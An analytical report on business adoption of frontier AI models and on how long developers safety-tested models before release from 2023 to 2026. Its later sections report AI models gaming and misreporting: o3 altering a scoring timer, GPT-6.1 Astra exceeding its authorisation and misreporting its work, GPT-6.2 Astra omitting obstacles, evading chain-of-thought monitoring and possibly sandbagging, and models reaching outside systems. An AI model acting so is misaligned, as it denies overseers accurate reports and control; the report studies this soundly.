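Opus 5 had a smaller share of July's spending than Fable 5, but customers could use it for only the last eight days of the month. If total spending was spread evenly over July, Opus 5 accounted for about 14% of spending in those eight days, against Fable 5's average of 8% for the whole month. The 14% is probably a little high because spending was rising fast, but Opus 5 had almost certainly overtaken Fable 5 in daily spending by the end of its first week or soon after.

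This comparison is close to an experiment on price. Anthropic released the two models within seven weeks of each other, they were similarly capable, and its customers could try either by changing the model name. The experiment is imperfect because Opus 5 had never been withdrawn from sale and many customers had reached it through a routine upgrade from Opus 4.8.

The list also shows that customers upgrade unevenly. Opus 4.6 still earned four times as much as the later Opus 4.7. Requests containing images cost about three times as much with Opus 4.7, which may have put some customers off. The customers who upgraded promptly to 4.7 may also have moved promptly on to 4.8, while slower upgraders stayed on 4.6.

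### Why Fable 5 spread slowly

Fable 5 was back on sale during the month Ramp measured, so the June withdrawal can't directly explain the low share. If customers had only been waiting for access, their use should have kept rising through August, but it stalled. Some customers may have hesitated to build on a model that the government had just restricted. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, also mentions customers who disliked the safeguards Anthropic had put on the model. Both objections would have remained after July 1, so the restrictions may have had some lasting effect.

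Price fits the evidence better, but businesses don't simply buy the cheapest tokens. According to Roytburg, Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI all year, and businesses had still flocked to Claude. Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of finished work. In Buntz's test of matching audio recordings to printed text, Opus 5 had a lower price per output token than Sol but cost 21% to 80% more per unit of work because it produced far more tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues on similar grounds that buyers care about value rather than cheap tokens.

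An expensive model can therefore sell well if it is sufficiently better than the alternatives. Fable 5's problem was that its closest alternatives, first Opus 4.8 and Sol and then Opus 5, were good enough for most work. In Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Ramp's co-chief executive Eric Glyman compares choosing a model to hiring for a job that needs an IQ of 120. Going from 90 to 115 makes an enormous difference, he says, but going from 120 to 150 may make none. He suggests accounting may be such a job. The comparison is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the low share of tokens that the strongest models process.

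Company rules reinforce these preferences. Kharazian told Roytburg that businesses were setting defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive models and towards mid-priced ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Ramp's own internal AI system lets employees choose a model but starts them on a cheaper one, and Glyman says the company is happy for its background coding agent to take 10% longer if it costs half as much. Other companies set a budget for each employee or send some requests to cheaper models, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*.

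Nobody has counted how many companies have such defaults, and the reports of them come mainly from Ramp. According to The Stack, Ramp now offers a router, which chooses a model for each request and helps customers control spending. Ramp therefore benefits commercially if businesses believe they overpay for frontier models, which could bias its explanations more than its payment figures.

Companies set defaults because of the price, so defaults aren't really a separate cause either, but they do affect how quickly employees switch models. Depending on which default one manager chooses, thousands of employees may move to a new model on the same day or never try it.

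### Two shares for the top models

Ramp reports the combined share of each vendor's most capable models. In July and August these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and by October they also included GPT-6 Astra. Ramp found that their share of tokens peaked at 53% in August and fell to 45% by early September. Kharazian later reported that their share of spending rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

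The first two of those four numbers are shares of tokens and the last two are shares of spending, so together they don't show a fall followed by a recovery. If the group had 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending at the same time, its tokens would cost on average about 2.6 times as much as those of other models, which is plausible. There is no published token share for October and no spending share for August, so the direction over the whole period is unknown.

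Even the fall from 53% to 45% could have happened without businesses abandoning the top models. OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. If use of the top models stayed flat and use of all the others grew by 38%, the top models' share would drop by that much. Ramp's weekly token volume grew by 37% in the four weeks to October 23, so growth of that size within a month or so is possible.

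The group is also a weak measure of how fast customers move to the newest model, because Ramp names model families rather than versions. A company still running February's Opus 4.6 would presumably count as a user of frontier models.

### Astra and the autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September. OpenAI's adoption rate rose by 1.1 points that month, its largest monthly gain since Ramp changed its method, and was unchanged in October. Because the rate doesn't capture upgrades, most of any effect of the release would have to appear in spending.

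In mid-September, Kharazian saw businesses spend more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, though Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week. The average price businesses paid OpenAI rose from $0.48 per million tokens in early September to $0.80 in the week to September 25, then fell to $0.46 in the week to October 23. This pattern is consistent with customers trying an expensive new model and then moving much of the work back to cheaper ones.

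Price cuts explain at least part of the later fall. In September, OpenAI halved the price of two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Ramp's totals and shares imply that OpenAI's token volume grew by about 27% between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, while spending on its models fell by about 14%.

Roytburg describes a similar rise and fall in average prices after the launches of Fable 5 and Sol. She may be right about Sol, but she dates Fable 5's launch to March. It launched in June, so it did not cause the March rise in Anthropic's average price.

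The new Opus 5.5 may have contributed to the jump in Anthropic's share of token spending between late September and late October. But spending on Anthropic's models had fallen by 13% in September, and comparing two single weeks can exaggerate a change. Google's share rose from 1.6% to 1.9% between the same two weeks. That figure covers all of Google's models, not just Gemini 4, and excludes businesses that get Gemini as part of Google's office software.

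Anthropic cut the price again with Fable 5.2, released on November 9 at 20% less than the version it replaced. If Fable 5 spread slowly mainly because of its price, Fable 5.2 should spread faster. In the week ending November 15, token spending in Ramp's sample was 12% higher than a month earlier, and token volume was 27% higher. These totals cover all models and include only a few days after the launch, so they can't show how much of the increase came from Fable 5.2. Ramp's published figures don't separate out GPT-6.2 Astra either.

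### Does each release move less than the last?

Soon after Fable 5's slow start, Sol took a quarter of OpenAI's tokens within about a month. Opus 5 came out two weeks after Sol and spread faster than Fable 5 from its first days. These two releases don't support the view, which Fable 5 has encouraged among some investors, that each new frontier model will shift less business use than the one before.

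A proper test would compare every release on one measure, such as its share of the vendor's tokens 30 days after launch. The available figures use different measures: Menlo counted the share of Anthropic's users who had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet, a16z counted companies with a model in production, and Ramp counted tokens and dollars. A company that ran Opus 4.5 in one application in January would count as a full adopter in a16z's figure but add very little to Ramp's token data. Comparing a16z's 75% with Fable 5's 6% would therefore suggest a large decline even if customers had behaved the same way both times.

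The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that businesses move quickly to a new model when it costs about the same as the one they use, and much more slowly when the price doubles and a cheaper model comes close. This makes a large difference to how much a developer under pressure to release early risks by waiting. Delaying Fable 5 by a month would have put at risk about a ninth of what these businesses spent with Anthropic, and less if they had used Opus instead. Opus 4.8 brought in nearly half of Anthropic's sales in July, so delaying its successor could have cost Anthropic much more if a rival had offered something better at the same price.

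Cheaper products can spread quickly. Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* describes Jev, a model built by TypeSafe AI for specific business uses, which gained one percentage point of businesses within a month of its release. SpaceXAI gained two percentage points in October with Grok Bot.

The kind of work businesses buy AI for is also changing. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. But the share from customer service and support teams had risen to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects those teams to prefer fast, cheap models. If their share keeps growing, the top models' share could fall even while programmers keep adopting each new one within weeks.

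## 2023 to 2025: how long models were tested before release

After training, safety testing is one of the few steps a developer can still shorten to release a model sooner. Press reports suggest that OpenAI cut it from about six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to days for o3 in April 2025. Both figures have some support, but they measure different things. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI without pay, apparently had more time with o3 than with the first o1 models the year before.

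### Which parts of testing take time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, describes two kinds of test. In a scalable evaluation, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks, scores the answers and compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance. Deep dives rely on people and include red-teaming, in which experts try to get the model to give dangerous help, as well as laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. More computers make the automated tests finish sooner, but they don't speed up the experts' work or laboratory experiments.

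Outside evaluators also need time to learn how to get a new model to perform at its best. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, which requires software that lets the model run commands and use tools. It had about ten days to test the first o1 models in 2024, and could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities because small improvements to the software had raised their scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

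Repairs are the hardest part of testing to plan. When testers find a problem, the developer may train the model further or add a filter. Either change may cause new problems, so the developer then has to repeat at least some of the tests. A model that passes every test the first time needs no repairs, so a short testing period isn't by itself a sign of carelessness.

### Six months for GPT-4, one week for GPT-4o

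OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the start of the company's work on a safe launch to early August 2022, about seven months before the release on March 14, 2023. Press accounts usually give the period as six months. Outside experts tested the model in high-risk areas that need specialist knowledge, and the card compares an early version with the released one. The period therefore included testing, retraining and launch planning, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that time was spent on testing.

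Some of that time was probably useful. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats an unnamed GPT-4 tester's claim that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. This is one person's memory, and it doesn't show that finding the capabilities took two months of work. Testers may have started looking for them late, or they may have appeared only in a later version of the model. But if the claim is right, a one-week test of GPT-4 could have missed them.

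OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That summer the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed the model's Preparedness evaluations, which look for catastrophic risks, into one week. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

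The one-week figure is better supported than the complaints because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed it, though he too spoke anonymously. He said a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

OpenAI had prepared for the short deadline in the weeks before the launch by holding dry runs and arranging for human evaluators in several cities to be available as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Using more evaluators can replace some calendar time, since ten experts working for one week put in as many hours as one working for ten weeks, although they have less chance to follow up each other's discoveries.

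In April the representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore not have delayed the launch, which removed one reason to play it down. But the plan offered no protection against a danger that takes more than a week to find, and the internal advisory group that reviews test results also had little time.

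Other testing of GPT-4o took much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive snapshots of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, to late June, about six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned multimedia functions that OpenAI had not yet released to customers. OpenAI published the card 87 days after the launch, on August 8, so businesses that moved to GPT-4o in its first weeks, as many did on Azure, did so without it.

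Two former employees made broader complaints. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. He had left in February, so he can't have been describing GPT-4o's final tests.

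### Days for o3

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing less time for safety testing, less than a year after the company had promised more. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story on April 11, five days before OpenAI released o3. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, and that one current tester called this reckless.

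Eight sources make it very likely that some testers had only days to run their tests, but they don't show that OpenAI spent only days testing o3. OpenAI (2025) states in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR worked on the two models over 15 days, and that government institutes in the United States and Britain also had early access. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* says METR had three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

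The comparison with GPT-4 is therefore uneven. The six months cover all of OpenAI's work to prepare GPT-4 for release, including fixes, while the "days" are how long some testers had with a different model. Many of GPT-4's testers might also have spent days or weeks on it.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI replied that automating many of its tests had made them faster, and that the checkpoints (intermediate versions) it gave to testers were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

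Automation partly answers the concern about shorter testing. A test that once took a person a week may now take an afternoon, and OpenAI has no good reason to run it slowly. But METR's results on o3 show why people still have to check what the model did. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster. In five of 24 attempts, it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. Without a check, its score would have been far too high. In other tests, a model might tamper with the scoring to appear harmless.

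The reply about checkpoints is harder to judge. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3. The system card says that outside assessors also received the final candidates for release, but it doesn't say how long they had access. METR's results still apply if OpenAI changed little after the tests, but they may be too low if OpenAI trained the model further on the skills METR was measuring.

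The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for some tests but had done so only with older, weaker ones. Fine-tuning here means training a special version of a model on dangerous material to see how much help a determined attacker could get from it. The safety report for o3-mini, released in early 2025, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment.

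This complaint is more serious than the one about how few days testing lasted, because OpenAI apparently did not run this test at all. A quick test may be just as good as a slow one, but OpenAI can't measure how dangerous a fine-tuned o3 would be without testing one.

### Late safety reports and a "code red"

In 2025, two of OpenAI's rivals created a different problem by publishing their safety reports well after the models went on sale. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and its model card, a shorter kind of system card, in mid-April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one about six weeks later. An outside adviser to xAI said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

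A company can finish its tests before launch and write them up afterwards, as OpenAI did with part of its work on GPT-4o, so a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or careless. But without a report, people outside the company can't tell whether a model was tested. Outside evaluators didn't provide the missing information either. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluation reports since 2023, and none covers a Gemini or Grok model.

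The delay also seems to have done Google little harm, since programmers on OpenRouter were using Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card appeared. A bank might well have waited for the card, but many early customers were willing to try the model without a safety report.

At OpenAI, the hurry was most visible in December 2025. In a memo, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the benchmark record until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

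Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could not have trained and tested a new frontier model in ten days, so most of the work must have come before the memo. The memo may still have affected the last weeks, when a company decides whether to run more tests or fix more faults. It is good evidence of competitive pressure, but no evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. The company published a system card with the model.

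### Who was the hurry for?

None of these accounts attributes the haste to enterprise customers. The Washington Post's sources blamed the launch date that company leaders had set for a model that would power ChatGPT. The Financial Times' sources pointed to competition from rivals including Google, Meta and xAI. The code red was about ChatGPT, which is mainly a consumer product, although OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 for professional work.

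The lack of any mention of business customers is weak evidence that they didn't matter. The people who spoke to reporters seem to have been mostly testers and safety staff, who know the deadline but may not know which contract depends on it. Pressure from "rivals" can also include the fear of losing customers to them. When OpenAI's testers complained about o3, Google had just taken the benchmark record with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's share of enterprise use was falling in Menlo's surveys. OpenAI's leaders had reason to worry about businesses as well as consumers, but no source shows that this worry determined the release date.

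In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave another reason for changing how it tests. It wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests therefore had to keep up. Technology is probably part of the reason for the faster pace, but a developer that can improve a model every two months doesn't have to sell every improvement.

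### What the 2025 framework changed

OpenAI published that announcement and the new framework on April 15, 2025, four days after the Financial Times story and one day before it released o3. The most criticized change is a "marginal risk" clause, which lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The clause applies when the rival's model has reached the High or Critical level. A model at the High level significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

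The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents harm only if an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model readily explains how to make the weapon, a refusal from ChatGPT protects few people and may get in the way of honest researchers. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a model. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it

- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
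- announces the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports criticism from Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He thinks a race to the bottom is speeding up. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid such a race, but the condition provides less protection than it seems to. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could cut its own to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition would prevent such a cut, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

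Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group is instructed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That applies to ordinary releases, without the three conditions. If the group takes the instruction seriously, it might accept somewhat weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking the clause.

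The clause applies to safeguards and doesn't allow OpenAI to skip or shorten a test because a rival is moving faster. It also can't have affected o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI released under the new framework, because the company judged both to be below the High level.

Other parts of the document affect testing time more. Every model it covers must go through automated evaluations, while the slower expert studies happen if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable ones are available. Smaller or fine-tuned versions of a model that was below the High level usually need no new safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they are much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI would no longer specifically test how persuasive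 its models are, although recent ones had reached its "medium" risk level.

A release can therefore comply fully with the framework after only the quick tests. This made the slow tests easier to leave out, though it doesn't mean OpenAI stopped doing them. METR and other outside groups tested o3, which came out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

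### Is there a trend?

The published testing periods all concern OpenAI, and no two of them measure quite the same thing.

| Model | Period | What it covers | Version tested | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six to seven months | Internal and outside tests, repairs, launch planning | Early and final | System card; press |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Apparently the launch version | Unnamed staff, confirmed by an OpenAI representative |
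| GPT-4o | Early March to late June | Outside red-teaming | Successive snapshots | System card |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days, for some testers | Internal and outside tests | Partly checkpoints | Eight unnamed people |
| o3 | 15 days | METR's tests | Earlier checkpoints | System card |

GPT-4 clearly had a much longer interval between the start of testing and release than later models seem to have had. After 2023, whether testing time rose or fell depends on the tester. The interval falls from months in the first row to days in the second and fourth, but GPT-4o's outside red-teaming began about ten weeks before launch, and METR's time with the models grew from about ten days for the first o1 models to 15 for o3.

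Access also seems to have improved in 2025. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models. METR depends on developers' goodwill for access, so she might be generous, but METR has also criticised its own tests, warning in its assessment of o3 that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage the risk.

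Customers also got METR's findings sooner. Its report on GPT-4o came out 86 days after the model's release, and its report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 132 days after. METR published its reports on o3 and GPT-5 on the day each model was released. Same-day publication shows that the results were ready by release, but not that the tests were thorough.

More frequent releases would shorten the testing time per model even if OpenAI did the same amount of testing each year. Its models set five benchmark records between April and December 2025, about 60 days apart. If it had tested each model for six months, it would have had about three in testing at any time. Some of the five, such as o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were more powerful versions of models it had already released and needed less new work. A fair comparison would count the testing behind a whole family of models, including what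 OpenAI learned from earlier members.

The record is probably biased towards bad cases, too, because staff who think they had enough time have little reason to talk to reporters. But Google, xAI and other companies whose figures are missing may have tested for shorter periods than any in the table.

The evidence is enough to conclude that OpenAI tested some of its later models under tight deadlines and had more time for GPT-4, but not that testing across the industry became steadily shorter or worse through the end of 2025. Developers could settle much of this question by stating in each system card when each group of testers received which version. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for METR is a partial example.

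## 2026: releases delayed, suspended or cancelled, and what the delays cost

The evidence on testing up to 2025 comes mostly from models that developers launched on schedule, so it can't show how much a late launch would have hurt them. In 2026, Anthropic had to take its strongest model off sale, OpenAI twice stopped training its newest models and cancelled a flagship release, and Meta postponed a model. If business customers buy less from a vendor that is late, some of the loss should be visible during these interruptions.

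Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security incidents in which models it was training or testing reached outside systems without permission. The table's last column gives the share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid the vendor, before and after.

| Interruption | Dates | Reason | Businesses paying the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic takes Claude Fable 5 off sale | June 12 to July 1 | Government order on national security grounds | 41.0% in May, 42.4% in June |
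| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Stronger controls after an incident | 39.7% in July, 39.8% in August |
| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 | The model's hacking abilities | 39.8% in August, 40.6% in September |
| OpenAI pauses training again | Late September until shortly before November 17 | Another incident | 40.6% in September and October |
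| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Expected in October; successor released November 17 | The model went beyond its instructions | 40.6% in September and October |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Disclosed in mid-September | Safety and security concerns | No figure |

None of the adoption rates fell, but the delays may still have cost vendors money, because an adoption rate can leave out most of a vendor's losses. Fable 5 is the best case to start with because Anthropic's revenue figures are also available.

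### Nineteen days without Fable 5

When a company chooses to postpone a model, weak sales afterwards may be due to a disappointing model rather than the delay. This is less of a concern with Fable 5, because the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it.

In an August article on Fable 5's slow sales, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in June, largely because of the suspension, and had since recovered. It put annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. It gave no figure for June, so how much growth slowed is unknown.

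By a rough estimate, the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 cost Anthropic between $150 million and $300 million, less than a tenth of one month's revenue. At an annual rate of $55 billion, Anthropic would earn about $2.9 billion in 19 days. Once Fable 5 was back, it accounted for about 11% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent with Anthropic, and 11% of $2.9 billion is a little over $300 million. Anthropic lost about that much if customers went without the model, and about half as much if they ran the same work on Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token. These figures would be too low if demand was unusually high just after the launch, or if the suspension made customers wary of Anthropic's other models.

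If Fable 5 provided 11% of July's revenue, it was earning at an annual rate of about $7 billion. Anthropic's total annual rate had risen by $18 billion since May, so most of the recovery, at least $11 billion, must have come from other models and products.

Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer. The Financial Times says revenue had risen almost sevenfold since the start of the year, which implies growth of nearly 40% a month up to May and about 18% a month from May to July. The most optimistic investors had expected July's annualised revenue to pass $80 billion. Fable 5 was on sale throughout July, so its suspension is not an obvious explanation for the shortfall. OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 that month at a much lower price, and few companies of any size can keep growing by 40% a month. Kharazian told the newspaper that the government's data retention rules had also held back Fable 5,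 and those rules could have put off customers after the model returned.

The 19-day suspension was also a weak test of whether customers would switch to a rival. No rival released a stronger model during it, and Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived eight days after Fable 5 came back. OpenAI's adoption rate stayed at 39.5% from May to June. A suspension of the same length could have hurt Anthropic much more if a rival had launched a better model during it.

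### OpenAI cancels a flagship

Unlike a suspended release, the two training pauses took nothing off sale, so customers have no reason to react until a later model arrives late. Axios put the August pause at two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On August 24 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown 35% so far that quarter, to more than $40 billion. That growth came largely from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had finished before the pause.

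OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited number of organisations. At launch, it promised paying ChatGPT users and API customers access over the following days, so the restriction was brief for most businesses. OpenAI gave the model's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, so companies that wanted Astra for security work had to wait longer than those that wanted it to write software or reports.

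GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer cancelling a planned launch because of its own test results. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says the model was due in October and internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and unauthorised actions. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done.

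Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. Business customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship than they would have with an October launch. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI kept releasing cheaper models. GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale by October 23, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26 at a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's price, according to the prices in Willison (2026).

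OpenAI's safety report for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes tests of whether the model obeys warnings, respects automatic reviews of its actions and avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.1 Astra had disappointed in similar areas. OpenAI held back the flagship but evidently not the rest of the 6.1 family, and most business tokens go to models below the top tier anyway.

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API during those weeks, on October 23, and Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index. GPT-6 Astra had 53 and cost five times as much per token, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. OpenAI's best model thus scored below a cheaper Claude and a Chinese model whose weights would soon be public. Customers who buy on test scores had good reason to leave OpenAI that month.

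### What OpenAI's customers did

There is no sign that they left in large numbers. OpenAI's adoption rate held steady in October, and token spending grew slightly faster there than at Anthropic.

But the share of businesses paying for any AI also rose by one percentage point in October, to 56.8%, according to Kharazian. OpenAI would have needed to gain about 0.7 points to keep pace. That is about 600 of the 85,000 businesses in the sample, and it might have won them with a new flagship. Some of those businesses may have chosen SpaceXAI, which gained more than two points with a new agent product, and a new Astra model might not have changed their minds.

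An AI company could lose much more revenue from customers giving it less work than from customers leaving, and the adoption rate doesn't measure the first kind of loss. If the 1% of businesses that provide most of OpenAI's revenue cut their spending there by a quarter but kept their accounts, OpenAI would lose about a fifth of its revenue from businesses while its adoption rate stayed the same.

Spending figures come closer to measuring such a loss, but they move too much for other reasons. Ramp reported that among the top 1% of spenders, median spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205, and suggested falling prices and engineers' summer holidays as explanations. By October the median was $10,200, 9% higher than in September. Even a substantial loss from the delay would be hard to see among swings of that size. OpenAI's share of weekly token spending fell by nine percentage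 points between late September and late October, roughly when customers would have been expecting GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's price cuts and the new Opus 5.5 could also explain the fall.

The companies' pauses also overlapped. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If both leading vendors slow down together, neither gains much from the other's delay, so we can't tell from the figures what would happen to a vendor that stopped alone. OpenAI's autumn suggests that a flagship can be several weeks late without driving away large numbers of customers, as long as the vendor has other good models to sell. How much work OpenAI's largest customers sent elsewhere is unknown.

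Meta's delay adds little evidence about the effects of delaying a release. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) gives the reason, but Meta seems not to have published the original launch date, and Ramp's monthly letters cover OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI rather than Meta. By November, Meta was selling Muse Ember, a small model priced to match the cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

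### What the extra weeks achieved

GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, matching the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier. The release didn't clearly put OpenAI back in the lead. OpenAI said the model beat Fable on a test of multi-step professional work at a fraction of the cost, but Willison found that it scored slightly behind Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks and described early reactions as mixed.

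The safety results were also mixed, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed commentary on the system card by Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major releases. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, including more monitoring for models that act against instructions and tighter containment during training and testing. It also made the model refuse more high-risk requests after tests showed that users could get around its safeguards more easily than before.

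On most alignment tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor communication about completed work was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled one, so it may still have improved a great deal on the cancelled model, but the delay did not fix the reporting problem.

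Two other results affect how much longer testing would help. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz suspects that the model held back in tests of biological knowledge, where OpenAI's tests found little progress but one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large gains. That is only his interpretation, and scores from different tests can differ for ordinary reasons. If he is right, another month with the same tests would help less than better ways to observe the model.

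OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release a flagship model in mid-November. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. No published evidence shows that either event determined the date. OpenAI had cancelled a launch seven weeks earlier, during the same rivalry, so it was evidently still willing to stop a release because of test results.

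### How long outside evaluators had

For o3 in 2025, OpenAI stated that METR had worked on the models over 15 days. No comparable figure seems to have appeared for a 2026 flagship. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. The outside evaluators included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular for hacking, and SecureBio and Sequitur for biological risks. Mowshowitz names them but doesn't say when they received the model. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, which take up about three of at least 69 pages.

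So it is unknown whether testing periods grew or shrank in 2026, but there is better evidence on how long some of the work takes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

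A computer can run 12 such attempts side by side in a day or two. Building the test took twice as long as the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so extra days before a launch would have made little difference if the test had not been ready. AISI warned that the models can probably do more than its results show. It tested versions without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI puts on its public models, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

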